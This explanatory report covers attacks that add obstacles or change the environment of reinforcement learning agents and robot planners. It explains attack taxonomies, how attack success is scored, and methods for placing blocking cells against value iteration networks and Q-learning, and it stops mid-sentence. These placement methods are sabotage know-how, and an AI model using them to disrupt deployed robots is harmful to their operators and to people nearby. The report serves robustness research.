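# Attacks that add obstacles or noise to a reinforcement learning agent's environment

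## Reinforcement learning agents and the parts of a task an attacker can change

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number as a reward, and over many attempts settles on behaviour that brings in more reward. The method has produced champion Go programs and controllers for robots and vehicles. Since 2017 researchers have shown that an adversary can make trained agents fail, mostly by tampering with the data that reaches them. An adversary can also change the environment itself, without tampering with the agent or its data.

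Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*, trained an agent to cross a square grid map from a start to a goal, past scattered obstacles. Once it could do this without trouble, they added a short straight wall, or baffle. The agent could have gone around the wall, as an agent using an older algorithm, Q-learning, did. Instead, it either never reached the goal or took at least ten times as long as before, sometimes hundreds of times. On one map, a wall left it stuck at square (15, 3), with the goal at (19, 19). With a different wall on the same map, it reached the goal but took 94 seconds. The trained agent in such an experiment is called the *victim agent*, and the change to its surroundings is called an *environment attack*.

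### The task on a small grid

A simple reinforcement learning task has an agent moving on a three-by-three grid from the bottom left square, (1, 1), to a goal in the top right, (3, 3), with squares labeled (column, row). The *state* is the square the agent occupies, and the *actions* are up, down, left and right. The *reward* is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. The *transition* rule determines which state follows from a given state and action. For example, moving right from (1, 1) leads to (2, 1), and moving against the outer edge leaves the agent where it is. In tasks where an action's outcome is uncertain, such as when a robot's wheels can slip, the transition rule gives the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *policy*, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In this example, the agent has learned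 to go right, right, up, up.

The whole arrangement is a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on how the agent got there. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, define the value of a state under a policy as the sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards scaled down:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,\right]$$

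Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first move out of $s$, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever chance may bring while the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a square next to the goal has a value of 1, a square two moves away has 0.9, and the start, four moves away, has $0.9^3$, or 0.729. A table or formula that gives such a number for every state is a *value function*. The *Q-value* is the same sum for taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

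$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

At (3, 2), directly below the goal, the agent chooses "up", which has a Q-value of 1, over "left". "Left" leads to a square with a value of 0.9, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

Suppose an attacker now puts a wall between (3, 2) and the goal. The agent can still reach the goal in only three moves, through (2, 2) and (2, 3). But the wall changes the transition for "up", so an agent that tries to move up from (3, 2) stays where it is. If its Q-values no longer change, "up" still has a value of 1 and "left" a value of 0.81, so the agent will keep trying to move up forever.

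### How four algorithms choose a move

Most of the early experiments on altered maps used one of four algorithms. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action and picks the action with the highest entry. After each move it corrects the entry it has just used. In the form that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, give, with $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $\alpha$ for the size of the correction, the rule is

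$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left(R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right)$$

Under this rule, the agent on the small grid stops bumping into the wall if it keeps learning. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each bump multiplies the entry for "up" by 0.95. After five bumps the entry is about 0.77, below the 0.81 for "left", so the agent moves left instead. A comparison between algorithms on an altered map therefore depends a good deal on whether the agents are allowed to keep learning there.

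The *deep Q-network* (DQN), which DeepMind presented in 2013 for Atari video games, replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the state as input, for example the game's screen, and outputs a Q-value for each action. The agent again chooses the action with the highest Q-value. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and a target Q-value.

*Asynchronous advantage actor-critic* (A3C), a 2016 DeepMind algorithm, trains an actor and a critic together. The actor gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates the value of the state. Training lowers the probability of actions that turn out badly. Many copies of the agent learn in parallel and pool their updates. The agent then chooses actions according to the actor's probabilities.

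A *value iteration network* (VIN) converts a picture of the whole map into a reward for each square, ideally high at the goal and negative near obstacles. It then recalculates the value of every square from the squares around it, repeating this enough times for the goal's reward to affect values across the map. Finally, it uses the Q-values for the agent's own square to choose a move.

Tamar and colleagues designed the VIN because ordinary networks could learn to solve a set of grid maps but did poorly on maps outside that set. This matters for environment attacks because adding a wall to a map creates a new map. A network that plans afresh on every picture should have an advantage, but it can still be attacked. The 2019 survey by Chen and colleagues lists attacks on all four algorithms in path-planning tasks.

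### Observations, actions and the environment

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by the part of the task the attacker changes. An attack on *observations* changes the data the agent uses to choose an action, for instance through malware in the software that processes camera images or interference with the wireless link between a robot and its computer. An attack on *actions* changes the command after the agent has chosen it. A flaw in the Bluetooth connection to a motor might allow this. An attack on the *environment dynamics* changes how the world responds to the agent's actions. The paper's examples are changing a road's surface and redistributing a robot's weight so that it may lose its balance when it moves as usual.

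Research at the time focused mostly on attacks on observations. Of the twelve attacks that Xiao and colleagues compare in their overview, ten act on observations, one on actions and one on the dynamics. They label only the attack on the dynamics "physical", meaning that someone could feasibly apply the change in the real world.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the difference between falsifying an agent's observations and changing its environment. Let $s$ be the true state and $x$ the agent's observation of it. An observation attack replaces $x$ with a different observation $x'$ but leaves $s$ unchanged. It has no effect if the agent takes the same action it would have taken given $x$. An attack on the dynamics leaves $x$ correct but changes the next state, so it affects everything that follows, even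 if the attacker intervenes at only one step.

On the small grid, a false reading of "wall ahead" at (3, 2) could turn the agent away from an open goal. A real wall on the same edge produces the same reading, but the reading is then true, so protecting the sensors does nothing against the wall. Encrypting the camera link would not help, and comparing one camera with another would reveal no fault.

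Attacks on images usually limit how far the altered data may depart from the original so that a person sees no difference, but an added obstacle such as a wall is visible. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, instead require changes to be plausible. They allow only changes that could have come about in the normal running of the environment, and they make them before the agent starts. They test the attack in Overcooked, a cooking game, where the attacker may put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. The size of the attack is the number of such changes. An onion on a kitchen counter is easy to see but doesn't look suspicious. The attacker also needs no access to the agent while it runs, unlike in most observation attacks. Since people move things around without any ill intent, Wang and Liu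 also treat their attack as a test of ordinary reliability.

They describe a moved object as a change to the starting state, while Xiao and colleagues describe it as a change to the dynamics. For a wall, the two descriptions are equivalent. A new wall changes the transitions if the state records only the agent's square, but if the state records the whole layout, the wall changes the starting state and leaves the rules the same.

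Other authors draw the boundaries in other places, which can confuse anyone who reads across this literature:

- Schott and colleagues treat a tampered command as one more way of altering the dynamics, because it changes what the agent's choice leads to.
- Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, file false observations and altered environments together, as attacks on the state.
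- Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the field into state, action, model and reward, with no separate heading for the environment.
- Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) do have such a heading, and it covers both transition probabilities and physical surroundings. Yet their driving example is a car that the attacker falsely inserts into the scene. If that car exists only in the data, Xiao and colleagues would call this an observation attack.

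Xiao and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for attacks that add walls or move furniture, because it separates changes to the environment from changes to the data about it.

### Attacks on a finished agent and attacks during training

The researchers trained the agent on the clean map and then tested it on the map with the baffle. Wu and colleagues call this an attack in the inference phase, though "deployment" is the more common word for robots. The attack does not change the agent's policy, so the agent crosses the map as before once the baffle is removed.

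An attacker who intervenes during training has a different goal, which is to make the agent learn a bad policy. In *environment poisoning*, the attacker does this by altering the environment in which the agent learns, and the agent keeps the bad policy when it is later used elsewhere. Wu and colleagues describe two examples. Rakhsha and colleagues worked out how to alter rewards, transitions or both as little as possible while still making the agent follow a policy the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues made small, hard-to-detect changes to the transitions, first attacking agents they could inspect and then ones they couldn't.

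Which parts of a task are worth attacking also depends on the timing. Schott and colleagues point out that an agent uses its reward function only in training, so falsifying rewards has no effect on a trained agent with a fixed policy. Changes to walls, friction and the positions of objects matter both during and after training. An agent that keeps learning after deployment is in both stages at once, so a wall that delays it also changes its later policy.

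### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the victim. Xiao and colleagues consider whether the attacker knows the *architecture* of the victim's neural network (the number and kind of its layers), knows its *parameters* (the numbers set by training), and can *query* it (feed it inputs and see the outputs). A *white-box* attacker has all three kinds of access, while a *black-box* attacker lacks the parameters but may have either or both of the others. Lei and colleagues add a *grey-box* attacker, who has part of the information.

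"Black-box" thus covers a wide range of attackers, including some with substantial resources. One such attack needs no contact with the victim. The attacker trains a substitute agent on the same task, finds a disturbance that defeats it, and relies on the same disturbance to defeat the victim. This requires the original training environment, which for a commercial robot may be no easier to obtain than the network. Another method only queries the victim, but it nudges each of the $n$ input numbers up and down to estimate how the victim responds, which takes $2n$ queries. A picture of 10,000 pixels would take 20,000 queries, and Xiao and colleagues rate this attack as too slow to run in real time. Their own attack on the dynamics also counts as black-box, but it depends on trying out changed environments and recording where the victim ends up in each. An attacker with a simulator and a copy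 of the agent can do that easily, but one who can only watch a warehouse robot from outside the fence cannot.

These grades don't cover knowledge of the map, which is separate from knowledge of the model. An attacker can have either without the other. A warehouse cleaner, for example, may know where every shelf stands but nothing about the robot's network. The wall-placing method of Chen and colleagues from 2018 needs both, because its inputs are the coordinates of the obstacles already on the map and the victim's own value estimate for every position. Calling it a white-box attack is correct but omits the map knowledge it requires. An attacker without access to the model may still learn the robot's usual route by watching it, and that alone could suggest where to put an obstacle. Experiments are needed to determine how much damage such a guess can do.

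### "Implicit" and "dominant" examples, and the several meanings of "noise"

Research on attacks of this kind began with images. Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda could make a classifier label it a gibbon, while a person still saw a panda. In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues called such cases *implicit adversarial examples*, meaning clean inputs with pixel-level changes that are spread over the whole input and invisible to people. They contrasted these with the *dominant adversarial example* ("dominant" here means roughly "overt"), a clean map to which someone has added physical obstacles that change the agent's local information and make an A3C path-finder fail.

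They justified the new category by what their agent perceives. At each step, the agent learns whether there is an obstacle at its position, which directions are open, and whether it has arrived. It never receives an image of the map, so adding faint noise to one would not affect it. A wall does affect what it perceives, because it changes which directions are open.

This reasoning applies to the agent in question but not much more widely. It rules out noise on a picture that the agent never gets, but an attacker with access to the robot could still falsify the few local readings it does get, which would also be an observation attack. Some path-finding agents don't work from local readings. A VIN starts from a picture of the whole map, so both pixel noise and a drawn-in wall can affect it. The pair of terms also links whether a change is physical to whether people notice it, but a physical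 change can go unnoticed, as Wang and Liu's onion does.

The word "noise" ordinarily means random disturbance, but in this literature it often means a change that an attacker has chosen carefully. The 2019 survey by Chen and colleagues defines a perturbation as noise added to clean material, and illustrates it with Atari screens with altered pixels and grid maps with extra obstacles. The caption describes both as the product of added noise. A paper whose title or abstract mentions "noise" in a path-finding task may therefore be about added obstacles.

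In robotics, noise can also mean a disturbance to the physics of the environment. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways of producing it. In one, a second trained program watches the current state and applies forces or shifts physical parameters as the agent moves. In the other, the attacker draws a set of physical parameters from a permitted range, typically once per attempt, and they stay fixed until the attempt ends. Because only a few parameters can change, the altered worlds tend to be more plausible. A slippery floor or an extra weight on a robot's arm is noise in this sense, even if every sensor reading is exact.

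## How a successful attack is defined and measured

An added wall or a moved object may change what an agent does without making it fail, so researchers have to decide which outcomes count as a successful attack. Their definitions vary widely. In one experiment, a robot arriving 1.75% later than usual counts as a success for the attacker, while in another the attacker has to make the task impossible.

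### A score for short walls

In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues count a wall as a successful attack in two cases: the agent does not end at the goal, or it gets there but takes longer than a threshold for normal runs. One score covers both cases:

$$F = w_1 \max(0,\; T - \varepsilon) + w_2\, d$$

Here $T$ is the time the agent takes, $\varepsilon$ is the threshold, and $d$ is the straight-line distance between the agent's final square and the goal. Time below the threshold adds nothing to $F$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ sum to 1, and $w_2$ is larger because Chen and colleagues consider never arriving worse than arriving late. The attack counts as successful if $F$ is above zero, and a higher score is supposed to mean a more effective attack.

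The definition gives no figures for the weights or the threshold, but they can be calculated from the paper's results for sixteen altered maps. On three of these maps, the agent reached the goal at (19, 19) late. Its distance from the goal was zero, so the score depends only on time. The scores are 13.75 for 85 seconds, 16.00 for 94 seconds and 19.75 for 109 seconds. Nine extra seconds add 2.25 and fifteen extra seconds add 3.75, which is 0.25 per second in both cases, so $w_1$ is 0.25. At that rate, the score of 16.00 corresponds to 64 of the 94 seconds being above the threshold, so $\varepsilon$ is 30 seconds. Since the weights sum to 1, $w_2$ is 0.75.

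For the twelve runs in which the agent never arrived, the paper lists the score and the square where the agent stopped, but gives the time only as $T_{max}$, which it does not define. These runs still allow a check, because the published score minus 0.75 times the distance gives the time's contribution.

| Map | Agent stopped at | Distance to goal | 0.75 × distance | Published score | Left over for time |
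|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 24.76 | 18.57 | 25.07 | 6.50 |
| A | (14, 15) | 6.40 | 4.80 | 9.80 | 5.00 |
| A | (8, 9) | 14.87 | 11.15 | 16.18 | 5.03 |
| A | (6, 6) | 18.38 | 13.79 | 18.79 | 5.00 |
| B | (15, 3) | 16.49 | 12.37 | 17.37 | 5.00 |
| B | (17, 9) | 10.20 | 7.65 | 12.65 | 5.00 |
| B | (15, 2) | 17.46 | 13.10 | 18.10 | 5.00 |
| C | (13, 8) | 12.53 | 9.40 | 14.40 | 5.00 |
| C | (16, 16) | 4.24 | 3.18 | 8.18 | 5.00 |
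| C | (6, 1) | 22.20 | 16.65 | 21.65 | 5.00 |
| D | (6, 0) | 23.02 | 17.27 | 17.27 | 0.00 |
| D | (19, 11) | 8.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |

Eight rows leave exactly 5, and the two on Map D leave 0, which supports the calculated weights. The row for (8, 9) is off by 0.03. The row for (1, 2) does not fit, because the formula gives 23.57 instead of the published 25.07. A distance of 26.76 instead of 24.76 would produce the published score, so a single wrong digit may be the cause.

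A time contribution of 5 means 20 seconds above the threshold, so $T_{max}$ would be 50 seconds. The time limit cannot have been that short, because agents facing other walls took 94 seconds to arrive on Map B and 85 on Map C. On Map D, $T_{max}$ would have to be 30 seconds or less, but one agent took 109 seconds to arrive there.

### What the score is good for

Because $T_{max}$ is low, a less serious result can score higher than a more serious one. On Map C, the agent that stopped at (16, 16) and never arrived scores 8.18. With a different wall on the same map, the agent arrived after 85 seconds and scores 13.75. The late arrival therefore counts as the more effective attack, although Chen and colleagues call non-arrival the more serious result. Distance has the larger weight, but this does not prevent the problem, because the formula adds squares to seconds. One square counts as much as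 three seconds, and there is no limit on the number of seconds. Any agent that arrives after more than about 63 seconds outscores the one stuck at (16, 16). If $T_{max}$ on Map C had been at least 85 seconds, the stuck agent would have scored at least 16.93, which is higher than the late arrival's score.

Straight-line distance is also a poor measure of how badly an agent is stuck. On the three-by-three grid from the previous section, an agent pushing against the wall below the goal is one square from the goal in a straight line but three moves away by the open route. The greatest possible distance also grows with map size, from about 13 squares on a 10 × 10 map to about 140 on a 100 × 100 map, so an average score over maps of different sizes would largely reflect their sizes.

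As long as both weights are positive, $F$ is above zero exactly when the agent fails to arrive or exceeds the threshold, so it still works as a yes/no measure of whether an attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues use it this way for their main results, such as generation precision, the share of generated walls that score above zero. The score can also rank late arrivals by time, or agents stuck on the same map by their distance from the goal, but it can't sensibly rank a late agent against a stuck one.

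Whether an attack counts as successful still depends on the threshold. In the one run where the wall had no effect by this criterion, the agent arrived after 8 seconds, but the attack would also have counted as a failure if the agent had taken 29 seconds. Time in seconds also depends on the computer, so a slower processor could make the same route exceed the threshold. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) avoids that problem by counting steps, which are the same for a given route on any machine. In its maze experiments, the environment arranges walls to maximize the number of steps an agent takes from one corner to the opposite one.

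### Solvable maps and clean runs

A fair test needs a *solvable* environment, one in which the agent can still reach the goal. If a wall seals off the goal, every agent fails, so we learn nothing about the victim from the failure. The Q-learning agent got round Chen and colleagues' baffles, which is evidence that the goal was still reachable. On a grid map, a breadth-first search is a more direct check. It spreads outwards from the start one square at a time, and shows whether any route remains and how long the shortest one is.

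In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add small boxes around a robot arm. The attack succeeds if it makes the task impossible, meaning that no collision-free path remains from the arm's starting position to any acceptable final position. They forbid boxes right next to the start or the goal to rule out trivial cases. The results are useful to anyone who has to keep a robot working, since they show that a handful of boxes can stop the arm from doing its task. But the planning software is correct to report failure when no path exists, so a successful attack isn't evidence that the software made a mistake.

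Tang and colleagues' measurement also differs a little from their definition. They record how often a planner finds a path within five seconds, over 500 attempts. The planners in their tests search by sampling arm positions at random, so they can miss a narrow gap when time is short. A planning success rate of zero is therefore strong evidence that the task has become very hard, but it doesn't prove that no path is left.

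A failure on an altered map also means little unless the agent normally succeeds. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that, on average, navigate three-dimensional mazes about as well as people do. They searched over maze layouts and found surprisingly simple ones in which these agents never reached the goal.

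Even if an agent does well on average, a particular map may be hard for it before anyone alters it, so a better baseline than the average is the same agent's performance on the same map without the change. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, which tested robots that plan with A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes. They ran each trip three times with an added obstacle and three times without. Repetition matters even more for an A3C agent, which may take different routes on the same map.

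### Random placement as a control

Even on a solvable map with a clean baseline, a high failure rate doesn't show that the attacker chose the position well, because any obstacle might have worked. The three-by-three grid has twelve borders between neighbouring squares, and the agent's route (right, right, up, up) crosses four of them. A wall on any single border leaves the goal reachable, but if the agent's policy is fixed, only a wall on one of those four stops it. An attacker who knows the route succeeds every time, while one who picks a border at random succeeds a third of the time, and only the difference between these rates is due to the choice of position.

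Tang and colleagues include such a control, with the same number of boxes placed at random in the permitted area. The benefit of choosing positions varies a lot with the number of boxes:

| Victim | Number of boxes | Success rate, random positions | Success rate, chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM* planner, scene 1 | 1 | 81.0% | 80.6% |
| PRM* planner, scene 1 | 3 | 79.4% | 38.6% |
| PRM* planner, scene 1 | 5 | 82.2% | 0% |
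| OpenVLA | 1 | 45.6% | 34.0% |
| OpenVLA | 3 | 43.6% | 0% |

With a single box in scene 1, the chosen position was no better than a random one. With five boxes, random placement had no visible effect, but the chosen positions stopped the planner every time. Across all scenes and planners, the average number of boxes needed to bring the planner's success rate to zero was between 39 and 93 with random placement and between four and five with chosen positions.

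The figures for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, also show why a control doesn't replace a clean run. The model failed 66% of the time with one box in a chosen position and 54% of the time with one box in a random position, so the choice of position accounts for about 12 percentage points. The remaining failures could be due to the mere presence of a box, or to a model that often fails at this task anyway. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the success rate without boxes, which the tables don't include.

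In a fair control, the random changes must be as large as the chosen ones. Xiao and colleagues compared their search for changes to the dynamics with a random search under the same limit on the size of the change. Sampling is unnecessary when the attacker may add only one obstacle to a small map. *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (Vemprala and Kapoor, 2020) charts whether a planner succeeds when a single obstacle is placed in each cell of a grid in turn. The share of cells where the planner fails is the exact success rate of an attacker who picks a cell at random.

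Both baselines that Chen and colleagues name are rival defences rather than other ways of placing walls, so their generation precision doesn't show how much better their walls work than random ones. They do report that walls close to the start or the goal often failed, which suggests that position matters.

### Regret

*Regret* builds the requirement of solvability into the measure itself. It is the difference between the best return possible in an environment and the return the agent obtains there. In the notation of Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, it is

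$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ describes the environment (for example, the positions of its walls), $U$ is the expected discounted reward, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that environment.

The small grid shows how this differs from a failure rate. With the same reward and discount factor as before, the best possible return is 0.729.

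| Situation | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Wall below the goal, agent arrives after 20 moves | 0.135 | 0.729 | 0.594 |
| Wall below the goal, agent never arrives | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Walls below and to the left of the goal, agent never arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent never reaches the goal after a single wall is added, that attack has the same failure rate as sealing the goal, because the agent fails every time in both cases. However, the single wall then has the highest regret in the table, while sealing the goal has zero regret because no agent could have done better. Regret also ranks late arrival and non-arrival correctly on one scale, which the score $F$ does not always do.

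The difference matters in practice when software designs the environments. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) describe an adversary rewarded only for lowering the agent's reward. It builds mazes with unreachable goals, because nothing lowers the agent's reward further. They instead rewarded the adversary for regret, to generate difficult but solvable mazes for training.

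An attack can do harm without increasing regret, which measures only the agent's mistakes. Suppose several walls leave only a six-move route across the small grid, and the agent takes it. The trip is now 50% longer, but the agent's regret is zero because its return of 0.590 is the best available. An operator waiting for a delivery would still count the delay as harm.

The main difficulty is finding the best possible return. On a grid map with known walls, a shortest-path search provides it. In more complex environments, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, point out, true regret is unknowable without an oracle, so researchers have to estimate it. The common estimates tend to break down in the cases that matter most for measuring attacks:

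- Dennis and colleagues train a second agent in the same environments and subtract the first agent's average return from the second agent's best. If both get stuck at the wall below the goal, the estimate is 0 instead of 0.729.
- Jiang and colleagues describe an estimate based on the highest return achieved so far in the environment. It has the same weakness if no attempt has yet reached the goal.
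- Mead and colleagues use the agent's own value function to estimate what was possible. But learned values can be too high. On the small grid, an agent stuck at (3, 2) still gives that square a value of 1, whether the other way into the goal is open or not.

To compensate for such errors, Mead and colleagues set the score of any environment the agent has never solved to zero, treating it as unsolvable. This makes sense for choosing training environments, but it would be a misleading measure of attacks, because an attack that stops the victim every time would score the same as no attack at all.

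*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that chance or limited observation can keep regret above its minimum however well the agent learns. An agent with only local readings, like Chen and colleagues' path-finder, can't know which way round a new wall is shorter. If it chooses the longer way, the resulting regret is due as much to missing information as to a bad policy. It is fairer to compare the agent with another that has the same limited view than with a search over the full map.

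### Delay, chosen targets and hazards

*Percentage delay* is an obvious measure for a robot that usually still reaches its destination. It is the extra time the attack causes, divided by the time the trip takes without the attack. It makes short and long trips comparable, but it is undefined when the robot never arrives, so those cases need a separate failure rate. Reporting the two figures separately avoids adding quantities in different units, such as seconds and grid squares.

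Szvoren and colleagues report both delay and success rate, and a high success rate can accompany a small delay. In one of their tests with a physical robot, the obstacle caused an average delay of 0.23 seconds on a trip of about 13 seconds (the 1.75% mentioned above), which they count as a success rate of 100%. With only three runs in each condition, a gap that small could be ordinary variation. They call the size of the delay the more meaningful measure.

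Their experiment also shows that regret depends on whether the obstacle is real. They add a false obstacle to the robot's map but leave the floor clear, which this report calls an observation attack. The robot's detour produces regret because the direct route is still open. If there were a real obstacle in the same place, a robot that took the shortest remaining route would have the same delay but no regret.

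Some attackers want a particular outcome, not just any failure. Xiao and colleagues let the attacker choose a state for the victim to be in at a given step, such as a certain position, and measure the distance between that state and the one the victim is expected to reach. When the attacking program searches for new dynamics, its reward is 1 divided by this distance. A robot that falls over in the wrong place scores poorly for the attacker by this measure, although it would be a complete success by task failure rate. Like $F$, the distance can combine quantities in different units, such as joint angles and speeds, so the result depends on how the researcher scales them.

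An agent can also complete its task and still cause harm, which neither delay nor failure rate would reveal. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to clear a desk. If someone has put a heavy object on top of the item the robot is about to remove, the robot can follow its instruction and make the heavy object fall. *EnvTrap* therefore counts an attack as successful if the robot causes no hazard in the original scene but causes one in the rearranged scene. The objects and the instruction must stay the same, and the task must still be feasible. The paper also tests a harmless rearrangement of the same objects, for much the same reason that others test random obstacles.

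Including a clean run in the definition separates the effect of the attack from hazards the robot would cause anyway. Liu and colleagues report how often robots cause a hazard in the rearranged scenes. They also report the share of scene pairs that count as successful attacks, meaning that the robot completes the task safely in the original scene and then causes a hazard in the rearranged one. A robot that knocks things over in every scene would raise the hazard rate without adding to the share of successful attacks.

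## Choosing single blocked cells against Q-learning, DQN and value iteration networks

The smallest obstacle an attacker can add to a grid map is one blocked cell. A 28 × 28 map has at most 784 places for it, and many of them make no difference to the agent. In 2017 and 2018, researchers published three methods for ranking a map's free cells by how much blocking each one would disturb the agent. One method targets value iteration networks, one targets Q-learning, and one targets deep Q-networks. These early methods use simple formulas and small maps. The 2019 survey by Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the attack on deep Q-networks, describes all three.

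### Value iteration networks: obstacles beside the route

Tamar and colleagues designed the value iteration network (VIN) to handle new maps, so one extra obstacle should have little effect on it. In 2017 Liu and colleagues (not the group behind *EnvTrap*) looked for a weakness in its planning. Errors in the rewards a VIN predicts can accumulate as it plans, and Liu's group expected that a well-placed obstacle could make these errors large enough to change the route.

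After some trial runs, they settled on three rules. An obstacle disturbs the route less the farther it is from the route. It works best near a turning point, where the route changes direction. It is less likely to work close to the destination. For a free cell $y$ with column $y_c$ and row $y_r$, each rule contributes one term to a score:

$$v_1 = \omega_1 \min_{x \in X} \sqrt{(x_r-y_r)^2+(x_c-y_c)^2}$$

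$$v_2 = \omega_2 \min_{t \in T} \max\left(|t_r-y_r|,\,|t_c-y_c|\right)$$

$$v_3 = \omega_3 \max\left(|g_r-y_r|,\,|g_c-y_c|\right)$$

$X$ is the set of cells on the VIN's planned route, $T$ is the set of turning points and $g$ is the destination. The term $v_1$ uses the straight-line distance to the route. The other two terms use the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances, which on an open map is the number of moves an agent needs if it can also move diagonally. A cell's score is the sum of the three terms, and the attacker blocks the cells with the highest scores.

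The weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ shrink exponentially as the distance grows, while $\omega_3$ is constant. This corrects $v_1$ and $v_2$, which as written seem to give distant cells higher values, the opposite of what the rules require. The product of distance and weight rises at first, peaks at a distance the attacker can set, and then falls towards zero. The function $d\,e^{-d/\theta}$, which peaks at $d = \theta$, has this shape.

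Suppose a route runs diagonally from (3, 3) to (12, 12) and then straight along the row to the destination at (24, 12). With that function, $\theta = 1$ and $\omega_3 = 0.01$ (values chosen only for illustration), three candidate cells score as follows:

| Cell | Distance to route | Distance to turning point | Distance to destination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 13), beside the turn | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0.856 |
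| (22, 13), beside the route near its end | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.388 |
| (12, 20), far from the route | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0.125 |

The method gives a score of zero to existing obstacles and to cells on the route, so it never blocks the route. If the VIN's route was the shortest one, it is still open and still the shortest after an obstacle is added beside it (assuming the agent may pass an obstacle's corner diagonally). A conventional shortest-path planner should therefore do no worse than before, and if the VIN now fails to arrive, its planning is at fault.

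Liu and colleagues trained a VIN on 10,000 maps of 28 × 28 cells. For testing, they took another 10,000 maps, removed those on which the VIN already failed, and used 5,000 of the rest. In one example, four of the five top-ranked cells changed the route. They also compared the ranking with random choices inside promising areas, such as those around turning points. These choices are harder to beat than random placement over the whole map because they already use one of the rules. The ranking still did better, especially when the attacker could add only a few obstacles. The success rates were modest, which they attributed to some test maps having the start and destination so close together that hardly any obstacle could interfere.

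They judged success by looking at the two routes. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples*, replaced this with automatic recognition, and in doing so produced useful figures on the attack. They used the 2017 method to make 5,000 pairs of maps, each pair identical except for one added obstacle, and sorted the results into four classes:

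| Effect on the VIN's route | Maps | Share | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not reach the goal | 1,632 | 32.6% | Yes |
| Takes a clearly different way ("fork") | 204 | 4.1% | Yes |
| Makes a small detour | 1,076 | 21.5% | No |
| Unchanged | 2,088 | 41.8% | No |

By this count the attack succeeded on 36.7% of maps. A single extra obstacle can considerably worsen the performance of a network designed to cope with new maps, but most such obstacles have little or no effect.

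The figure needs some caution. Wang and colleagues count a fork when the two routes are more than four cells apart both horizontally and vertically, regardless of the new route's length. On a grid with diagonal moves, different routes can have the same length, so some of the 204 forks may not have lengthened the robot's route. Their formula for an unreached goal compares the last cell of the old route with the last cell of the new one, so an attack would count as successful if the VIN got stuck in one place on the clean map and in another on the altered map. Liu and colleagues removed maps on which the VIN already failed, but Wang and colleagues do not describe doing so. Wang and colleagues also describe detours as routes that bypass the added obstacle, which suggests that some obstacles were on the original route.

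### Q-learning: four measures of position

Xiang and colleagues (2018) applied a similar idea to Q-learning. Their method, as Chen and colleagues describe it, starts from a "key point" $k$ on the map and rates every candidate cell $a$ by four factors:

- **Energy points.** These are evenly spaced points on a line from $k$ towards a second point $k'$, at positions $k + i\,d'\,(k'-k)/\lVert k'-k\rVert$ for $i = 1, 2, \dots$, where $d'$ is the spacing. Obstacles on this line are supposed to work better.
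- **Distance to the key point.** This is $|a_c-k_c|+|a_r-k_r|$, the number of horizontal and vertical moves between the two cells. A shorter distance makes interference more likely.
- **Distance to the route.** This is the smallest such distance between $a$ and any cell on the agent's original route. Again, closer is better for the attacker.
- **Angle.** This is the angle at $k$ between the direction of the candidate cell and the direction of the goal. It is zero if the cell lies straight towards the goal.

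The survey does not explain how to choose the key point, but the method's full name, "start point-based adversarial attack", and its listed inputs suggest that the choice depends on the agent's starting position.

The four numbers then go into a weighted sum:

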